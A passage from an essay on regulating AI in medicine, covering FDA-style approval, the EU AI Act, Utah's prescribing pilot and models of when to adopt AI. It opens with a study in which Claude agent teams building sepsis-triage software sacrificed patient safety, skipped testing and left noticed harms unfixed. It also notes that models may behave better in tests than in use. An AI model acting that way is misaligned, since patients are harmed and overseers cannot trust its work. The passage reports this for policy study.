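Teams of agents raise a further difficulty. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged. The agents could not meet both goals and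 had to choose how much of each to give up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Statistically, those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap, but they explained much less in a second task, a news recommender. All the models came from one company.

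In the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements. These results partly support Goldfarb's advice to allocate responsibility first, and they suggest that the allocation should be specific and come with the power to act.

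The experiment also counts against his view that judgment simply moves to the vendor. The people who wrote the instructions never said how much money a missed case of sepsis was worth, so the agents decided. The single agent and the team had the same vendor and training, but they decided differently because somebody had organised their work differently. A safety lead that is a program cannot pay damages or go to prison, so if such a team built software for a real hospital, a court deciding who was responsible would have to consider the company that assembled the team as well as the one that trained the model.

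## What a regulator should approve, and when

Agrawal would rather have a public body test AI before anyone relies on it than leave the matter to courts, which usually step in after somebody has been hurt. In *The Economics of AI* (2024), a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, he said that if he could work on one AI policy, he would design an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for every regulated industry that adopts AI.

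### An FDA for every regulated industry

Agrawal begins with the light switch, which does the same thing every time. Most products are like this, but drugs are not. Suppose 1,000 people take a new drug in a trial. It helps or does nothing for 990 of them, and the other 10 become very ill. Nobody can say in advance which 10, because nobody knows exactly how the drug works. The FDA approves the drug if its benefits are large enough to justify the harm to a few people.

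He thinks AI needs the same treatment, since a model might do well in 98 per cent of cases and badly in 2 per cent for reasons nobody fully understands. His agency would run each product through a large set of simulated cases, including rare and awkward ones. It would approve the product if the benefits far outweighed the harms, and test it again after every update. Simulations need no human volunteers, so he expects them to be much faster and cheaper than drug trials.

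The plan is meant to lead to more AI. Agrawal says that before the FDA existed, few companies would invest heavily in drugs because customers could not tell real treatments from fake ones. Wallsten, the interviewer, suggested that the plan would create an enormous bureaucracy and asked whether Agrawal would impose it on the start-ups at the Creative Destruction Lab. Agrawal replied that many of them would love it, because investors hesitate when the rules are unclear. That is plausible, but he offered no survey, and founders who expect to fail a test have less reason to welcome it.

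Agrawal would exempt work that nobody regulates when humans do it, such as customer service. After an airline's chatbot in Canada gave a customer wrong advice, the case went to court and other companies began to ask about their own liability. Agrawal thinks that this legal pressure is enough without further regulation. Insurance underwriting is different, because the law already forbids underwriters to discriminate against certain groups. This boundary is easy to apply, but it assumes that the reasons for not regulating human work also hold for software. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every customer, which is far more people than one mistaken call-centre worker would mislead in a day.

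Goldfarb also wants proof that a tool works, but he wants it from real use. He told the Technology Policy Institute that nearly every drug in late-stage trials has a plausible explanation of why it should work, and many still fail. He therefore agrees with Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and economist at Berkeley, that regulators should ask whether medical AI saves lives in practice, not whether anyone can explain it. A trial in practice includes doctors who ignore the tool's warnings and patients who never come back, whereas a simulation includes them only if someone has modelled them.

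Goldfarb's comparison with lift inspections supports the same conclusion. An inspector checks a particular lift in a particular building and later returns to check it again, whereas Agrawal's agency would be more like one that approved lift designs without ever visiting a building.

Approval also requires judgment in the economists' sense, which means deciding how much each outcome matters. If *B* is the average benefit to the 990 people and *H* is the average harm to the 10, the drug is worth approving when 990*B* is greater than 10*H*, or when *H* is less than 99 times *B*. Testing shows how many people fall into each group, but someone still has to put values on *B* and *H*. For a predictive tool, those values depend on what people do with the prediction.

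### The heart-attack predictor in hospital and at home

Chapter 18 of *Power and Prediction* describes an AI, which Obermeyer helped build, that predicts which emergency patients are having a heart attack. Doctors have to decide whom to test when chest pain may be only acid reflux and the tests are expensive and invasive, but a missed heart attack can kill. According to the book, the AI makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the average doctor. In an emergency department it would be a point solution, because it would improve one decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb then imagine it working equally well on data from a smartwatch. A pharmacist or family doctor could then treat many people who would otherwise need to go to hospital.

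*Diagnosing Physician Error*, a set of slides by Obermeyer, provides evidence for the hospital version. Among the 1 to 2 per cent of patients at highest predicted risk, those who arrived during shifts that tested more people were 32 per cent less likely to die over the next year. Testing was wasteful on average, but doctors and hospitals that tested less also cut the valuable tests. This shows that the right tests matter, but not that doctors given the predictor would order them, and Goldfarb says that when doctors overrule well-tested algorithms, their patients do worse on average.

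Moving the same software into the home changes most of what a regulator would need to know:

| | Emergency department | Watch at home |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People ill enough to seek help | Mostly healthy people |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary and perhaps invasive test | Worry, a trip to hospital, perhaps unnecessary treatment |
| Cost of a missed heart attack | Severe, but staff may still notice the symptoms | Severe, and the wearer may take silence as reassurance |
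| Who acts | The doctor who orders the test | The wearer, then perhaps a pharmacist or family doctor |
| Who might be liable | The hospital, the doctor or the software's maker | The maker of the watch or software, or whoever relied on its reading |

The change of population alone can turn a useful tool into a nuisance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor catches 90 per cent of heart attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people who are not having one. Among 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 100 are having a heart attack, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. Among 100,000 watch wearers, of whom 10 are having a heart attack, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 500 is then right, though the software's error rates have not changed. Tradeoffs' *How Smartwatches Could Lead Doctors to Overtreat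 Patients* (2023), a column by a doctor, raises a similar worry about the heart alerts that watches already give.

An agency that looked only at the two accuracy figures would approve both versions. The FDA could look further, because American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use. It could treat the home version as a new product and ask for new evidence. That would address the change in population, but it would not help much if a hospital later closed emergency beds because it expected the watches to keep people away.

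### Approving the hospital as well as the software

Two years before *Power and Prediction*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argued in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that regulators should look beyond the software, because the results of medical AI vary with staffing, training, workflow and payment far more than the results of a drug do. Their example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the American public health insurer, encouraged its use with extra payments in the early 2000s, but a later study found that doctors who used it did no better at detecting cancer, and in some ways did worse.

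Another of their examples is a problem for Agrawal's plan to retest each update in simulation. The FDA had described software that warns hospital staff when a patient is about to become unstable, and asked what should happen if a new version gave the warning 15 minutes earlier with no more errors. The new version is plainly better in a simulation, but nurses on a ward might see nothing happen for 15 minutes after an alarm and learn to ignore it.

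Insurers can also change how a tool is used. A regulator might approve software on the understanding that doctors can always overrule it. If insurers then paid only for the treatment the software recommended, doctors would rarely overrule it.

Gerke and colleagues say a full system view might mean approving a tool for one hospital at a time, with named users and a review of staffing, local insurers and liability law. Britain's fertility regulator does something loosely similar when it licenses individual clinics to perform mitochondrial replacement and also approves each patient. But medical AI covers many more products and places. Gerke and colleagues conclude that regulators can't take the full approach because they lack the expertise, money and political support, and can't control how people behave, and add that it might hold back innovation.

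Gerke and colleagues recommend smaller steps. Regulators could require trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use the tool, staff training, and continued monitoring of how doctors respond. The FDA had already done some of this in 2018, when it required the maker of IDx-DR, an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease, to train users to take good images. Gerke and colleagues also suggest that hospitals think of themselves as hiring an AI rather than buying one, since an employer keeps assessing new staff after the interview.

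They also observe that more autonomous software could be easier to regulate. If no human intervened between the prediction and the result, a regulator could learn a lot by rerunning old cases. Simulation therefore suits an AI that acts alone better than one that advises a doctor, provided the simulated cases resemble the real ones.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the FDA's method would work for the most advanced general-purpose models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must produce evidence through testing, and the regulator uses that evidence to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They find four main difficulties.

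1. **The product keeps changing.** A drug is a molecule that stays the same, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product.
2. **The company that uses a model may not be the one that built it.** The user's choices affect the risk, but the user often lacks the expertise and access to test the model properly.
3. **Nobody has a full list of the possible harms.** Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Testers of AI mostly study dangers that someone has already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.
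4. **Rules are hard to enforce.** A laboratory might not report a new model, or might move abroad. A model can also be dangerous before release, because someone could steal it.

Even the FDA struggles to follow up on drugs after approving them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI agency that relied on monitoring after approval could have similar trouble.

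These objections are weaker against Agrawal's proposal than against a licence for all advanced AI, because he would test products industry by industry. The heart-attack predictor has a known maker, a stated purpose and two obvious ways to go wrong. The objections are stronger if a hospital builds its own predictor on a general-purpose model, which the vendor then updates for unrelated reasons.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug approval depends on other institutions. Licensed doctors decide who takes a drug, and courts punish negligence. The FDA can concentrate on the drug itself partly because others supervise its use, but many industries that adopt AI have nobody in the doctor's role.

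Still, Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn gradually too. Training an advanced model also takes so much computing power that authorities might be able to detect it.

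### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives separate duties to those who make AI and those who use it. Makers of high-risk systems must check before sale that they meet set standards, which Carpenter and Ezell distinguish from approval. For many high-risk uses, the maker does this check itself. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system in their work, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it performs. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act phases in these duties, starting with those for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has had power to enforce since August 2026.

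The Act counts emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital that sorted patients with the heart-attack predictor would have duties of its own. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes, such as those wearing the watch at home. Unless a clinic or insurer ran the service, the watch's maker would have duties but nobody would have to supervise how people used it. The Act therefore covers the tool and the organisation that uses it, but nothing wider. A regulator applying it would not learn whether an insurer had made the software's advice impossible to refuse.

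### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried something closer to approval of a whole arrangement, on a very small scale. In October 2026 it began letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Doctors supervise it in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the AI makes them up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

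The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with a company lasts 12 months and covers only the service described in the company's proposal. The company must follow its own safety protocol, and every party must sign any change to that protocol. The company may not sell patients' data or use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The liability rule prohibits the disclaimers that Goldfarb described on home health apps. The state stresses that relaxing certain rules does not mean it endorses the technology.

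The stages would reveal common problems but could miss rare ones. If a treatment harmed one patient in 100, as in Agrawal's drug example, the chance of seeing no harm among the first 500 patients would be under 1 per cent. If it harmed one in 1,000, the chance would be about 60 per cent. That risk of missing a harm may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same schedule would be much too short for a tool that decides who might be having a heart attack.

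### Whether to adopt early or wait

Utah's approach assumes that some problems appear only when people use a product. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) builds a formal argument on that assumption. It finds that if regulators can discover harms only through use, faster adoption is often better, especially when society can reverse it.

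His model has two periods. In each, full adoption of AI brings a benefit *b*. If the AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The probability that it is harmful is *μ*, and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of full adoption, so full adoption always reveals the truth. When adoption is reversible, adopting fully at once is worth:

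*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last term is the gain from continuing if the AI proves safe. If it proves harmful, everyone stops, so the second period adds nothing.

Take *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *δ* = 0.9 and *μ* = 0.35, which are invented values. The first period alone has an expected loss of 0.05, so someone who ignored learning would refuse the AI. Counting the second period, full adoption is worth about 0.54. (The 2024 manuscript of Gans's article turns the formula into a limit on *μ* but gets a sign wrong. The limit should be (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), or about 0.49 here.)

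If adoption is irreversible, society must live with a harmful AI in the second period too, and full adoption becomes a loss of about 0.10. Adopting the AI at a little under half of full scale is still better than refusing it altogether. It is worth about 0.09, because it gives a fair chance of discovering harm while limiting how much of that harm becomes permanent.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. The best policy is to start with the industries where damage would be smallest and add the others gradually. A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because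 a more powerful technology would also do more damage in a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20 per cent initial chance of being disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. They stress that nobody knows the true values, so these figures are not a timetable for AI. They also show that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

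Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people will learn of it over time, however few use the technology, so they lose little by waiting and learn as much as they would by using it. Gans assumes that people can observe nothing until the technology is used. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest experiments in a few industries. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work when laboratory conditions resemble those in the world, as with many physical products, but doubts that they show how people will change their behaviour in response to AI.

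The other important assumption is reversibility. When adoption is permanent, Gans also advises caution to anyone who would otherwise have adopted AI at once. His model may understate the risk of early adoption because it assumes that one period of full use reveals any harm with certainty. Some harms take years to appear, and by then people may depend on the technology.

Gans's argument does not fit easily with Agrawal's FDA model. In his manuscript, Gans cites *Power and Prediction* in support of checking AI before release, but adds that regulators may be able to intervene sooner if they let people use it first. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) also finds that holding companies liable after harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. Each policy could make sense for different products. Simulation can find errors in the software, but regulators can only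 learn how nurses respond to an early alarm once it is in use.

But there is most to learn from using redesigned systems, and those are the hardest to reverse. A hospital can switch off a predictor that advises its doctors, but if it has sent patients home with watches and closed emergency beds, it may need years to rebuild what it had. It could learn more safely by giving watches to a few hundred patients and keeping the beds open until it had compared the results.
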